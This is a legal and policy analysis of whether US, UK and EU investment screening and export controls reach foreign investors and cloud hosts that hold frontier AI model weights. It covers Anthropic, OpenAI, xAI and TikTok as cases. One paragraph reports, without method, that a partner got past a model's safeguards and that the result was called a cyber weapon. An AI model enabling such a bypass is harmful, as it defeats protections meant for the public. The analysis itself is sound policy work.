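CFIUS gets its powers from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, and Part 800 of the Treasury Department's regulations sets out the details. *Final FIRRMA Regulations Part 800 Unofficial* describes two kinds of deal that CFIUS can review. The first could give a foreign person control of an American business. The second, which Congress added in 2018, is a smaller investment that brings certain rights or access to information.

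A "foreign person" is a foreign citizen, government or company, or any company that one of these controls. An American subsidiary of a foreign group therefore counts as foreign. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign person* section shows that a company with mostly American shareholders also counts if a foreign citizen controls it. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company are American companies headquartered in the United States. Foreigners own many of their shares, but no foreign investor controls any of them.

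Control means the power to decide important matters for a company, whether or not the investor uses it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* section, these matters include ending major contracts, moving research facilities and setting the rules for confidential technical information. The regulations set no percentage at which control begins, and their examples show that an investor's rights can matter more than the size of its stake:

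| Foreign investor's stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | Appoints one of seven directors, with standard protections for small shareholders | No |
| 20% | Has permanently given up any power to control the company | No |

Control can also come from a contract, so in principle a foreign host could control a developer without owning any shares. The US test of control is harder to meet than the UK's test of material influence, because the host would have to be able to make the developer's decisions, not just influence them. A contract that let the host set the developer's security policy might be enough. An ordinary contract to rent servers probably would not be, even if the developer depended heavily on it.

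### Smaller investments and access to weights

CFIUS can review a smaller foreign investment only if the American business is sensitive. The regulations call such a company a "TID U.S. business", for technology, infrastructure and data. It develops critical technologies, performs certain work on critical infrastructure, or keeps sensitive personal data about Americans. The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of three things, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered investment* section:

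- access to the company's important non-public technical information
- a seat on the board, an observer's place at its meetings, or the right to nominate a director
- a role, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive data

CFIUS can review foreign investments even when the stake is small. In one example, a foreign company buys 4% of a business that makes a critical technology and may send an observer to board meetings, so CFIUS can review the deal. It could also do so if the investor had no observer and only had to be consulted about licensing the technology. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from review of these non-controlling investments, but not from review of deals that give them control of a business.

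Custody of weights would most naturally fall under access to technical information. But the Code of Federal Regulations defines such information narrowly, as non-public knowledge about critical infrastructure or information necessary to develop or produce a critical technology. The source code of an oil pipeline's control system is one example. A model's weights are at least as revealing as source code, but they count only if the model is a critical technology, which depends mostly on whether US export-control lists include it.

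A developer could also qualify as sensitive because of its data. Millions of people tell chatbots about their health, and holding health records on more than a million people can be enough to qualify. If data were the only reason, CFIUS could review a foreign investor that received a board observer seat without the weights, but it might have no power over one that received only the weights.

### Getting the weights without buying a business

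CFIUS reviews investments in businesses, and a company can obtain weights without making one. The examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions* and the sections that follow it draw this line in several places:

| What the foreign company gets | Can CFIUS review it as a takeover? |
|---|---|
| A company's proprietary software alone | No |
| The software with customer lists, branding and website | Yes |
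| A licence to manufacture with a company's technology | No |
| An empty warehouse | No |
| The warehouse with its staff, equipment, customer list and software | Yes |
| A new factory that it builds itself | No |

No example mentions AI, but weights bought alone seem closest to the software in the first row. CFIUS apparently could not review a foreign company's purchase of a full copy of a model's weights if no staff or customers came with it. A licence as broad as Microsoft's from OpenAI would resemble the third row if the foreign company bought no shares. A hosting contract transfers even less. Other laws, especially export controls, may still forbid such a transfer.

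CFIUS also generally does not review loans. It will consider one if a default is likely to give the foreign lender control of the business, or if the loan comes with rights that lenders do not usually have, such as the right to appoint directors.

CFIUS is more flexible about notes that convert into shares. It considers how soon the investor could convert them, whether the investor decides when, and whether what the investor would receive can be determined in advance. CFIUS may immediately count the rights gained by converting if the investor can convert at any time after six months and would then own half the company. It would disregard those rights for the time being if conversion depended on an event outside the investor's control and the number of shares was unknown.

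If Amazon were a Japanese company with the same contracts, CFIUS could probably have reviewed its investment, provided Anthropic counts as a sensitive business. The main reason is that the right Amazon had in 2024 to advise Anthropic's managers resembles the consultation right in the regulations' example. Amazon's notes matter less because they convert into non-voting stock, so counting them early would add little to its power. In a review, CFIUS could have asked who at Amazon was able to read the weights, and required background checks, independent audits or a limit on which staff could enter the data centre. Because Amazon is a US company, CFIUS cannot ask it these questions or impose these conditions, even though its servers and rights are the same.

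### Five ownership and hosting patterns

| Pattern | Can CFIUS review it? | What would trigger a review | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American investor that also hosts, such as Amazon with Anthropic | No | Nothing, unless a foreign person gains control of the investor | The shares, the hosting and any licence to the weights |
| Foreign shareholder that does not host, such as SoftBank with OpenAI | Sometimes | Control, or one of the three rights in a sensitive business | Passive stakes and ordinary loans |
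| Foreign host that owns no shares | Rarely | A contract that lets the host make the developer's important decisions | Ordinary hosting, and a sale or licence of the weights alone |
| Foreign investor that also hosts | Often, but only because of the investment | Control, board rights, a role in decisions, or technical access that comes with the investment | Hosting that is legally separate from a passive investment |
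| American host in a foreign-owned data centre | Depends on the site | A foreign purchase of an existing American data-centre business | New buildings, most leases and sites abroad |

Nscale, a British company that rents AI chips to Anthropic, is an example of the third pattern if it owns no Anthropic shares. Even if it kept a complete copy of Claude's weights on its servers, CFIUS would have no investment in Anthropic to review. If it bought a small stake, it might qualify for the exemption for British investors.

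In the fourth pattern, the order of the deals can matter. CFIUS can review a change in an existing foreign investor's rights, so it might be able to review a later hosting contract that gave the investor new technical access. But a foreign host that signed the hosting contract first and then bought a small passive stake could argue that the shares gave it no new access. CFIUS can still review a deal that the parties designed to avoid review, but it would first have to learn about the deal and show that they designed it for that purpose.

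Once CFIUS has cleared a foreign company's direct control of an American business, the regulations generally do not let CFIUS review that company's later purchases or new rights in the same business. A foreign owner could therefore move a developer's weights onto its own servers later, unless CFIUS had made the owner agree to conditions at the start.

In the fifth pattern, Amazon or Microsoft may run the servers while another company owns and guards the building and maintains the cooling, and the developer may not know about the risk this creates. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note, describes American data centres as distinctively attractive targets for foreign adversaries, partly because of the sensitive data and controlled chips inside them. The landlord's staff would not normally have passwords to the servers, but some attacks on secure hardware need only physical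 access.

CFIUS can review a foreign company's purchase of an American business that already runs data centres. If the company instead builds a new data centre, even one that could hold the same model weights, CFIUS can step in only under separate real-estate rules, which mainly concern land near military bases and other sensitive sites.

Foreign investors can also buy into the host instead of the developer. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a medical-device company pays another company to store its patients' data, and both count as sensitive businesses. An American cloud company that stores enough sensitive personal data is therefore also a sensitive business, and a foreign investor seeking a seat on its board could face a review. CFIUS could then consider the weights on the cloud company's servers, although its authority to review the investment would come from the personal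 data.

### MGX, G42 and OpenAI

Abu Dhabi's investments in OpenAI come closest to the fourth pattern, but they involve two companies. MGX, a state-backed investment company, bought OpenAI shares in October 2024 and in January 2025 became one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. By June 2026 MGX had raised nearly $50 billion from outside investors and was investing it in OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres, according to Dina (2026), *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*.

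G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that helped found MGX, is building OpenAI's Stargate UAE data centre there. OODAloop's *OpenAI commits to giant U.A.E. data center in global expansion* reports that the United Arab Emirates' national-security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls G42. He also chairs MGX. The shareholder, MGX, and the data-centre owner, G42, are separate companies, but the same senior official of a foreign government leads both.

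G42 is paying for the buildings and would own them. It probably also owns the chips, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a profile by the AI research group Epoch AI. Custody would be divided, because OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate the data centre, controlling its software and deciding who can log in. If they also choose the guards and technicians, G42 would have little practical access, but the companies have not published those terms.

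The partners announced in May 2025 that Stargate UAE would provide "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers to users' requests (SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). The servers will need the models' weights to produce those answers. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start in 2026, but Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on 18 November. No public evidence shows that OpenAI had put weights there by then.

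The site may also become harder to guard. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that, after Iran named the planned single campus as a target, the UAE is replacing it with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Spreading out the servers makes a missile strike less damaging, but it probably puts copies of the weights in more buildings.

#### What CFIUS could and could not examine

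CFIUS could review MGX's investment in OpenAI if MGX gained control or one of the three rights. A passive purchase would fall outside its powers. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential by law, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reviewed this investment.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations* section also requires some foreign-government investors to report a deal before completing it. This rule generally applies when the government owns at least 49% of the investor and the investor is buying at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. MGX's stake in OpenAI is almost certainly far below 25%. A second reporting rule, for critical technologies, depends on export controls.

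CFIUS cannot review the data centre itself, because it is in Abu Dhabi and is not an American business, and OpenAI's contract to use it is not an investment in OpenAI. To consider G42's physical access to the weights, CFIUS would have to connect that access to MGX's shares in OpenAI. Under the regulations, CFIUS considers whether several foreign owners of an American business are related or answer to the same government. But that provision covers only companies that each own part of the business, and G42 has no announced stake in OpenAI. CFIUS might treat G42 as an indirect owner because it helped found MGX, though that would depend on details that neither company has published.

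#### Security terms attached to chips

The US government gained influence over the Abu Dhabi site by controlling the supply of chips. OpenAI said it developed the agreement in close coordination with the government (OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*). In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

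In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a Middle East Institute memo, Soliman (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips. The approval would therefore supply only about 7% of the chips for the full Stargate UAE, or about a third of those for its first 200 megawatts. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both may acquire a total of 100,000 advanced chips a year. G42 will need further American approvals as the site grows, so the US government will have repeated chances to change the terms.

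G42 says it will run the chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", which it developed with guidance from both governments. According to G42, the system is meant to verify where the chips are and who physically controls them. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* describes other safeguards in the system, including staff screening, access controls, continuous logging and barriers between different users' work.

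These measures mainly address the risk that somebody will move the chips or let a Chinese company use them. Several would also help protect weights from hackers and dishonest employees. They offer less protection against G42's own leaders, because G42 runs the system. But G42 has a strong reason to behave well, since the United States could refuse it more chips. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board, can also see some of what the company does.

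Soliman urged the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements, including those on physical security and leaks of technology. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the requirements cover weights. OpenAI describes protecting its models as a core part of its approach to foreign partnerships and says it is in contact with export-control officials (OpenAI). OpenAI may have insisted on its own strict terms.

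The financial ties may soon grow. In November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. More money alone would not bring the investment under CFIUS's jurisdiction, but a new right to nominate a director could.

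### Humain and xAI

Humain is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. In November 2025 it and xAI announced plans to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and make Grok available across the country. Early in 2026 Humain invested $3 billion in xAI. SpaceX then bought xAI, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. The combined company was valued at $1.25 trillion, and $3 billion is about a quarter of one percent of that.

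Here one foreign company is both the shareholder and the planned host, so the deal fits the fourth pattern better than OpenAI's does. If xAI runs Grok in a Humain data centre, Grok's weights will be on machines in a building that a Saudi state company owns. But the partners' plans are not evidence that any weights are there yet. In October 2026 Humain agreed to add 84 megawatts of Nvidia equipment, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The customer could be xAI or another company.

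The American security terms again come from the chip approval, which put the same general conditions on Humain as on G42. The public statement about the approval does not mention Grok or xAI.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI changed what CFIUS could review, because SpaceX builds rockets and so plainly develops a critical technology, while it might have been unclear whether xAI alone did. If Humain now received an observer seat on SpaceX's board, CFIUS could review the change even though Humain's stake is tiny. Without such a seat, the stake would probably remain outside CFIUS's powers, as would Humain's data centre in Saudi Arabia. SpaceX also runs servers for Anthropic, so its rocket business indirectly gives CFIUS some power over foreign influence on a company with custody of Claude's weights.

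### TikTok and Oracle

The US government has paid close attention to custody in one case, though the model is TikTok's algorithm, which predicts which videos will hold each user's attention. The app belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and American officials feared that China could use it to collect data about Americans or influence what they watched.

CFIUS had jurisdiction because ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, a video app with many American users, in 2017. ByteDance did not seek approval beforehand. CFIUS opened a review two years later, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The order led to years of litigation and negotiation. In 2024 Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control. The law also ruled out cooperation with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm.

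A new American joint venture took over in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data. Besides owning a stake, Oracle stores the algorithm in its American cloud and, as the "trusted security partner", checks that the venture follows the government's security terms.

The government regarded Oracle's custody of the algorithm as a safeguard. Oracle is an American company, so keeping the algorithm on its servers prevents ByteDance from reaching it directly, and American courts and officials can hold Oracle accountable for what happens there. MGX's stake was also acceptable, although Abu Dhabi's government backs it, because the 2024 law was aimed at companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

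However, the Biden administration rejected custody by Oracle as inadequate without a change of ownership. TikTok had begun sending all its American traffic through Oracle's cloud in 2022, and had proposed that Oracle inspect its software. But a host can control access to its servers without understanding all the software they run. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review TikTok's existing code, and ByteDance's engineers would still have written the software.

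#### When the host is a competitor

Oracle has no short-video app that competes with TikTok, so it would gain little by copying the algorithm. The family of Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, may have a conflict of interest because it controls the film and television group Paramount, which competes with TikTok for viewers' time. But Oracle itself would lose money if TikTok's American business lost value.

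By the earlier calculation of when theft pays, Oracle's 15% stake should deter it from theft even without a penalty, because Oracle would probably capture almost none of any business TikTok lost. Google owns a similar share of Anthropic but could gain more from theft because it sells a competing model.

If the government had chosen Google to host TikTok's algorithm, the arrangement would still have kept the algorithm away from ByteDance, and Google might have protected it from hackers as well as Oracle does. But Google owns YouTube, one of TikTok's main competitors, so TikTok's new owners would have had to trust a competitor with one of their most valuable assets. The host's nationality reduces the risk from a hostile government, but not the commercial temptation to copy, alter or delay a competitor's product.

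Oracle's role as inspector would also make less sense for a host that competes with the developer. Oracle can credibly watch for interference by ByteDance because it has no obvious reason to help ByteDance, but it is a poor judge of its own conduct. If Google hosted a competitor's model under similar terms, an independent company would have to do the inspecting.

Google staff who secretly copied Claude would have reason to hide the copy from Google's ordinary security checks, which would make it easier for foreign spies to steal. This weakens the argument a national-security official might make, much as Karnofsky did about terrorists, that the copy would be only a commercial matter if Google kept it secure.

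## How British and European investment screening treats custody

CFIUS cannot review Amazon's position at Anthropic because Amazon is American. Under the UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, ministers can review deals in which an investor of any nationality, including British, gains control of a company or an asset. The Act defines assets broadly enough to include model weights, so getting a licence to use them almost certainly counts as gaining control of an asset, while renting servers to a developer probably does not.

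### What the British Act covers

Since January 2022 British ministers have been able to "call in" a deal, which means opening a national-security assessment of it. They can then clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or undo it. They cannot call in deals completed before 12 November 2020.

Under the UK rules, an investor gains control of a company if its share of the stock or the votes rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. It also gains control if its votes let it pass or block resolutions, or if it acquires material influence over the company's policy. The rules cover foreign companies that operate in the UK or supply customers there, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

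The share test includes non-voting stock, which the American merger-filing rules leave out. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is still below the first threshold of 25%, and would stay below it if Amazon exchanged all its notes for stock. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, roughly 27% in October 2025, is above that threshold. Whether Microsoft crossed it in that month's reorganisation depends on how the Act would treat its earlier interest.

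The government interprets material influence in light of the CMA's merger guidance, according to *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*. The Act therefore does not cover Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. The CMA dated that influence to 2019, before the cut-off, and an investor that already has material influence cannot gain it again under the Act.

Investors must notify the UK government and wait for approval when they cross a share or voting threshold in a company that does certain work in the UK in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Without approval the deal is void, and the investor risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater. A stake in an American developer that merely sold to British customers would not need approval, although ministers could still call it in for review.

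Ministers can act whatever an investor's nationality, though nationality can affect how worried they are. The government explains this in its *National Security and Investment Act 2021: Statement for the purposes of section 3*, which sets out how it expects to use the power and gives the example of a British company with poor information security that buys a sensitive part of another business. The same reasoning would let ministers ask how well a host protects weights, even if the host came from a friendly country.

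### Changes to the AI sector

The regulations in force since 2022 cover companies that research, develop or produce AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. A developer of general language models could dispute whether its work falls into any of these categories.

In July 2025 the British government proposed adding the development of systems that create or improve AI capabilities to the AI sector in its screening rules, and removing companies that only use off-the-shelf AI internally. Its consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025), estimated that these changes would remove up to 50 businesses from the sector and reduce notifications by up to 10 a year.

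Some companies and law firms replied that the draft still covered routine business. In its March 2026 response to the consultation, the government said it would limit the definition mainly to companies that create or modify AI systems, and would exclude the use of another company's AI under licence. It planned to put new regulations to Parliament later that year. The older definition applies until such regulations take effect.

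The same package would add third-party data centres and certain cloud companies to the data-infrastructure sector. The government refused to exempt small data centres because some are critical. Anyone buying more than 25% of a company that hosts AI models in the UK would then probably have to notify the government. Ministers could then examine the buyer, but the host would not have to report which weights it holds.

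Nobody has to notify the government about acquiring an asset, and the proposals would not change this. But the Act already lets ministers extend the notification duty to particular kinds of asset by regulation, so they could require notice of licences to the most capable models' weights without a new Act of Parliament.

### Whether custody is control of an asset

The Act defines assets to include "ideas, information or techniques" with industrial, commercial or other economic value. Its examples include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights are not among the examples, but they are plainly information with economic value.

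Information counts as an asset under the Act, wherever it is stored, if somebody uses it in connection with activities in the UK or to supply customers there. A copy of Claude's weights in Virginia would therefore qualify if Anthropic used that model to serve British customers. A model that a developer used only inside its American offices might not qualify, even if it were the developer's most capable.

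To gain control of an asset, a company must acquire "a right or interest in, or in relation to, the asset". As a result, it must be able to use the asset, direct how others use it, or do either to a greater extent than before. Use includes altering or destroying the asset. Applied to the three forms of custody, the wording gives different answers:

| Form of custody | What the host may do with the weights | Control of an asset? |
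|---|---|---|
| Licence to the weights | Use them in its own products | Almost certainly |
| Managed model service | Run them and sell access to its customers | Probably |
| Rented capacity | Store them, and perhaps suspend the service or delete the file | Probably not |

#### Licences

A licence is a right to use something, so it meets both parts of the test. The government's *National Security and Investment Act: guidance for the higher education and research-intensive sectors* confirms that even a non-exclusive licence to a university's intellectual property gives a company control of an asset. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models should therefore give it control of an asset too. The October 2025 agreement extended the licence to models developed after AGI, which the earlier licence had excluded, so Microsoft could arguably use OpenAI's technology "to a greater extent" than before.

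Ministers can probably no longer review that extension. They have up to five years to review a deal that nobody notified, but only six months once they become aware of it. Microsoft and OpenAI announced the agreement publicly, so if ministers learned of it then, the six months ended in April 2026. They could still review a future licence.

#### Managed services

Amazon has permission to run Claude's weights on Bedrock and sell access. The Act does not require the host to use an asset for its own purposes or to be its only user. In an example from the government's general guidance, a company makes a reviewable acquisition by signing a contract to use another company's manufacturing equipment, without buying it. The government's guidance for the energy industry, *Applicability of the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, likewise says that a company can acquire the right to operate an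 asset through an operating contract.

Amazon, not Anthropic, controls the accounts in which Claude runs on Bedrock, which weakens any objection that Amazon only provides a service on Anthropic's instructions. Amazon could also object that power stations and factory machines are poor analogies for a file. The argument that the host controls the weights would have been much weaker for Microsoft's Foundry while Anthropic ran Claude there itself.

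#### Rented capacity

When a developer rents servers and runs its own software on them, the host gets a right to payment. The host may be able to copy, alter or destroy the weights, but that ability comes from owning the machines, and the Act requires it to result from a right in relation to the asset. A host that secretly copied the weights could also use them without having acquired any right, so the theft would not be a reviewable acquisition.

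A minister who wanted to review a rental contract could point to the rights it gives the host. Many cloud contracts let the host suspend a customer or delete its data when the contract ends, and deleting the only copy of a model would destroy it. The minister could also rely on the breadth of the words "in relation to". However, the developer normally has copies elsewhere, and the right to switch off a server is not obviously a right to decide how the developer uses its model.

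The higher-education guidance also suggests that a cloud host does not gain control by holding a developer's weights. In one example, a company supplies equipment to a university laboratory and gains no control, because it cannot decide how the university uses the laboratory or its intellectual property. The comparison is imperfect because an equipment supplier normally leaves after delivery, while a cloud host continues to run the machines.

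The Act applies more readily to the customer in a server rental contract than to the host, because servers are physical property and the customer acquires a right to use them. If Anthropic rented servers from Amazon in London, ministers could more easily review Anthropic's control of the servers than Amazon's access to Anthropic's model weights.

### What guidance and past cases show

None of the ten examples in the higher-education guidance concerns a cloud host, but two examples in the section 3 statement raise similar issues. In one, a university licenses AI technology to a logistics company, whose minority shareholders might gain access to related data that their own government could then demand from them. In the other, a company buys a business to obtain the right to use source code that helps run British air traffic control. The government expects it would probably call in the second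 deal, even though the buyer would not fully own the code.

Both examples show that the government considers who can obtain sensitive information as well as ownership. Both involve an acquisition that the Act plainly covers, so neither shows that physical access alone would be enough for the Act to apply.

In July 2022, ministers used the asset rules to block a licence that would have let a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology, even though the deal involved no shares. The case supports treating a licence to model weights as control of an asset, but we can learn little from it about a host that has no licence.

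Such interventions are rare. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that the government cleared 95.6% of notifications without further action after reviewing them. According to the law firm Ashurst's *Quickguide UK National Security and Investment Control Regime*, the government called in 49 of the 1,079 notifications in one reporting period. It called in only seven deals that nobody had notified. This low number matters for licences and managed services, because ministers usually have to find those contracts themselves.

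Outsiders cannot easily tell whether ministers have considered an argument based on custody. The government publishes notices of its final orders, which impose conditions or block deals, but does not generally name the deals it clears. It could have assessed and cleared a cloud company's contract with an AI developer without the public knowing.

### The EU's revised regulation

The EU has replaced its 2019 rules on screening foreign investment with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026), the Council of the EU adopted the regulation on 8 June 2026, and it will apply from 17 January 2028. It will not cover deals completed by that date.

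EU member states screen investments themselves. The European Commission and other member states can comment on a deal, and the reviewing country must consider their views but makes the final decision. Every member state will need a screening system, although 26 of the 27 already had one, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. National rules can go further than the EU's minimum requirements.

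#### Which AI companies need approval

Foreign investors will need approval before investing in an EU company that researches or develops general-purpose AI models suitable for space or defence uses, general-purpose models with "systemic risk", or AI systems based on either. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A company that only hosts such models does not fall under this AI category. It may still need approval for foreign investment if its government considers it critical digital infrastructure, and the regulation names cloud providers as candidates. A foreign company building a new data centre does not need approval under the EU rules, although a member state may require it.

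#### Access to technology

For the regulation to apply, a foreign investor must make capital available and gain "effective participation in the management or control" of an EU company. It can gain that participation through contracts as well as shares, and the regulation's introduction mentions "leverage resulting from supplier relationships". A small stake could therefore be enough if the developer depends on the investor's computing.

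Microsoft's tiny investment in Mistral, which did not depend on Azure, would probably not have met the EU's definition of foreign direct investment. The definition covers "an investment of any kind", so it is doubtful that a host that received shares in return for computing could avoid it by arguing that it had provided no capital.

Once an investment qualifies for screening, reviewers must consider its effect on critical technologies, the protection of intellectual property and the investor's ability to obtain sensitive information. They must also consider whether foreign law could force the investor to share information with intelligence agencies without proper oversight. They can then limit the investor's access to technology, require cybersecurity measures or make the investor keep specified data in the EU.

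If Google bought 5% of Mistral, gained real influence over its decisions and hosted its most capable model, French reviewers could ask which Google engineers could read the weights, and could require Google to block their access. If Google hosted the same model without investing, there would be no investment to review under the regulation. The regulation also would not cover a French-owned cloud company that held the same stake and hosted the same model.

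### Britain, the EU and the United States compared

| | UK | EU, from January 2028 | US (CFIUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investor's nationality** | Any, including British | Non-EU investors, including through their EU subsidiaries | Foreign investors only |
| **Assets without a company** | Yes, including licences, but no duty to notify | Not by themselves, though reviewers consider them when judging an investment | Generally no |
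| **Contracts without shares** | Yes, if they give a right to use an asset or material influence over a company | Only with an investment of capital, though contracts can help show influence | Rarely, if they give control of a company |

CFIUS has no role in Amazon's relationship with Anthropic because both companies are American. Amazon is foreign in the EU, but so is Anthropic, so a member state could review the relationship only by treating one of Anthropic's European subsidiaries as the target. British ministers could probably review Amazon's right to run Claude on Bedrock, because British customers use it and Amazon's nationality is irrelevant. They would still need to suspect a risk to British national security, which would be a serious accusation against a company that already hosts much of the British government's data.

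SpaceX would be harder to cover under any of the three, because although it hosts Claude, it has no announced stake in Anthropic and no known licence.

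## Laws that protect weights whoever owns the shares

Export controls, security laws and trade-secret law apply to the weights themselves, so they can cover a host such as SpaceX that investment screening would probably miss. But most of the security duties fall on the developer, which has to impose them on its host by contract.

### The export rule that nobody enforces

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or information abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls in the United States, and its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the control list. The rule covers closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, except those less capable than the best open-weights model. Sending a covered model's weights to any other country requires a licence,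 with an exemption for companies based in the United States or 18 other listed places, mostly close allies.

An exempt company could store the weights almost anywhere outside China and other countries under American arms embargoes, but data centres outside the listed places had to meet set security guidelines. Google could therefore have run a covered model in Singapore only in a data centre that met the guidelines. They did not apply in London or Virginia, because BIS was worried about weights reaching hostile countries rather than what Google might do with them.

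In the rule, BIS also warned cloud companies about customers whose parent company is based outside the listed places. If a host trains a covered model for such a customer, the customer may send the weights to its parent's country without a licence, and the host may have helped it break the law. BIS told hosts to ask these customers about their plans. It did not treat hosts as a threat to the developers they serve.

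In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the US Congress's audit office. Many later accounts describe the rule as withdrawn, but the department had never completed the formal steps to rescind it. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a draft final rule in February 2026 but withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

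The dormant rule could still affect CFIUS reviews, because BIS controls these weights for "regional stability", one of the grounds that make an item a critical technology in those reviews. A developer of a covered model might therefore count as a sensitive business, even though nobody would currently punish it for exporting the weights. No published case tests this argument.

### The legal basis of the June 2026 order

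The Commerce Department did not use the 2025 rule when it acted against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. It sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

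- **The Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **A regulation on military intelligence** lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits badly, because the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also treated sending a prompt to a model as a controlled export. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, but the Senate had not passed it when the letter went out. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

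The legal case for export controls is much stronger for weights than for prompts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who gets an answer never sees the weights, whereas giving someone the weights probably does "release" the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for these powers. A narrower order covering only the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, but would have applied to foreign staff who handle the files.

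According to Rozenshtein, the government acted after a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, showed that it could get past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Getting past safeguards takes only ordinary access to the model, so hosting it gave Amazon no special advantage here. But the episode shows that an investor and host can hurt a developer through a regulator without accessing the weights.

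On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the entire requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including the part about foreign employees, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The two models no longer need a licence under that order, but the department could send another letter to any developer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

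One newer rule does bind hosts, though not American ones. Since January 2026, a company applying to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China or Macau has had to verify that any buyer renting out computing power will restrict who receives model weights trained on those chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

### When a host's copy counts as an export

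If Anthropic copies Claude's weights to Amazon's servers in Virginia, it exports nothing. The export regulations cover sending an item out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, and a change of user within a single foreign country. A transfer between two American companies within the United States is none of these. The copying can count as an export if the servers are abroad or the host's staff include foreign nationals.

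If Amazon runs the model in Mumbai, the weights have left the country, so Anthropic or Amazon has exported them, even though the same two American companies are involved. Encryption can postpone the export. The regulations generally do not count unclassified data as exported while it stays encrypted from sender to recipient and no third party has the means to decrypt it, as long as nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries. This exception could cover an encrypted backup in Mumbai, but not a server there that decrypts the weights to answer questions.

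Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers engineers on temporary work visas, but not American citizens or permanent residents. If an Indian engineer at Amazon on such a visa opened Claude's weights in Seattle, Amazon would have made a deemed export to India. The export would need a licence only if a control on those weights applied to India.

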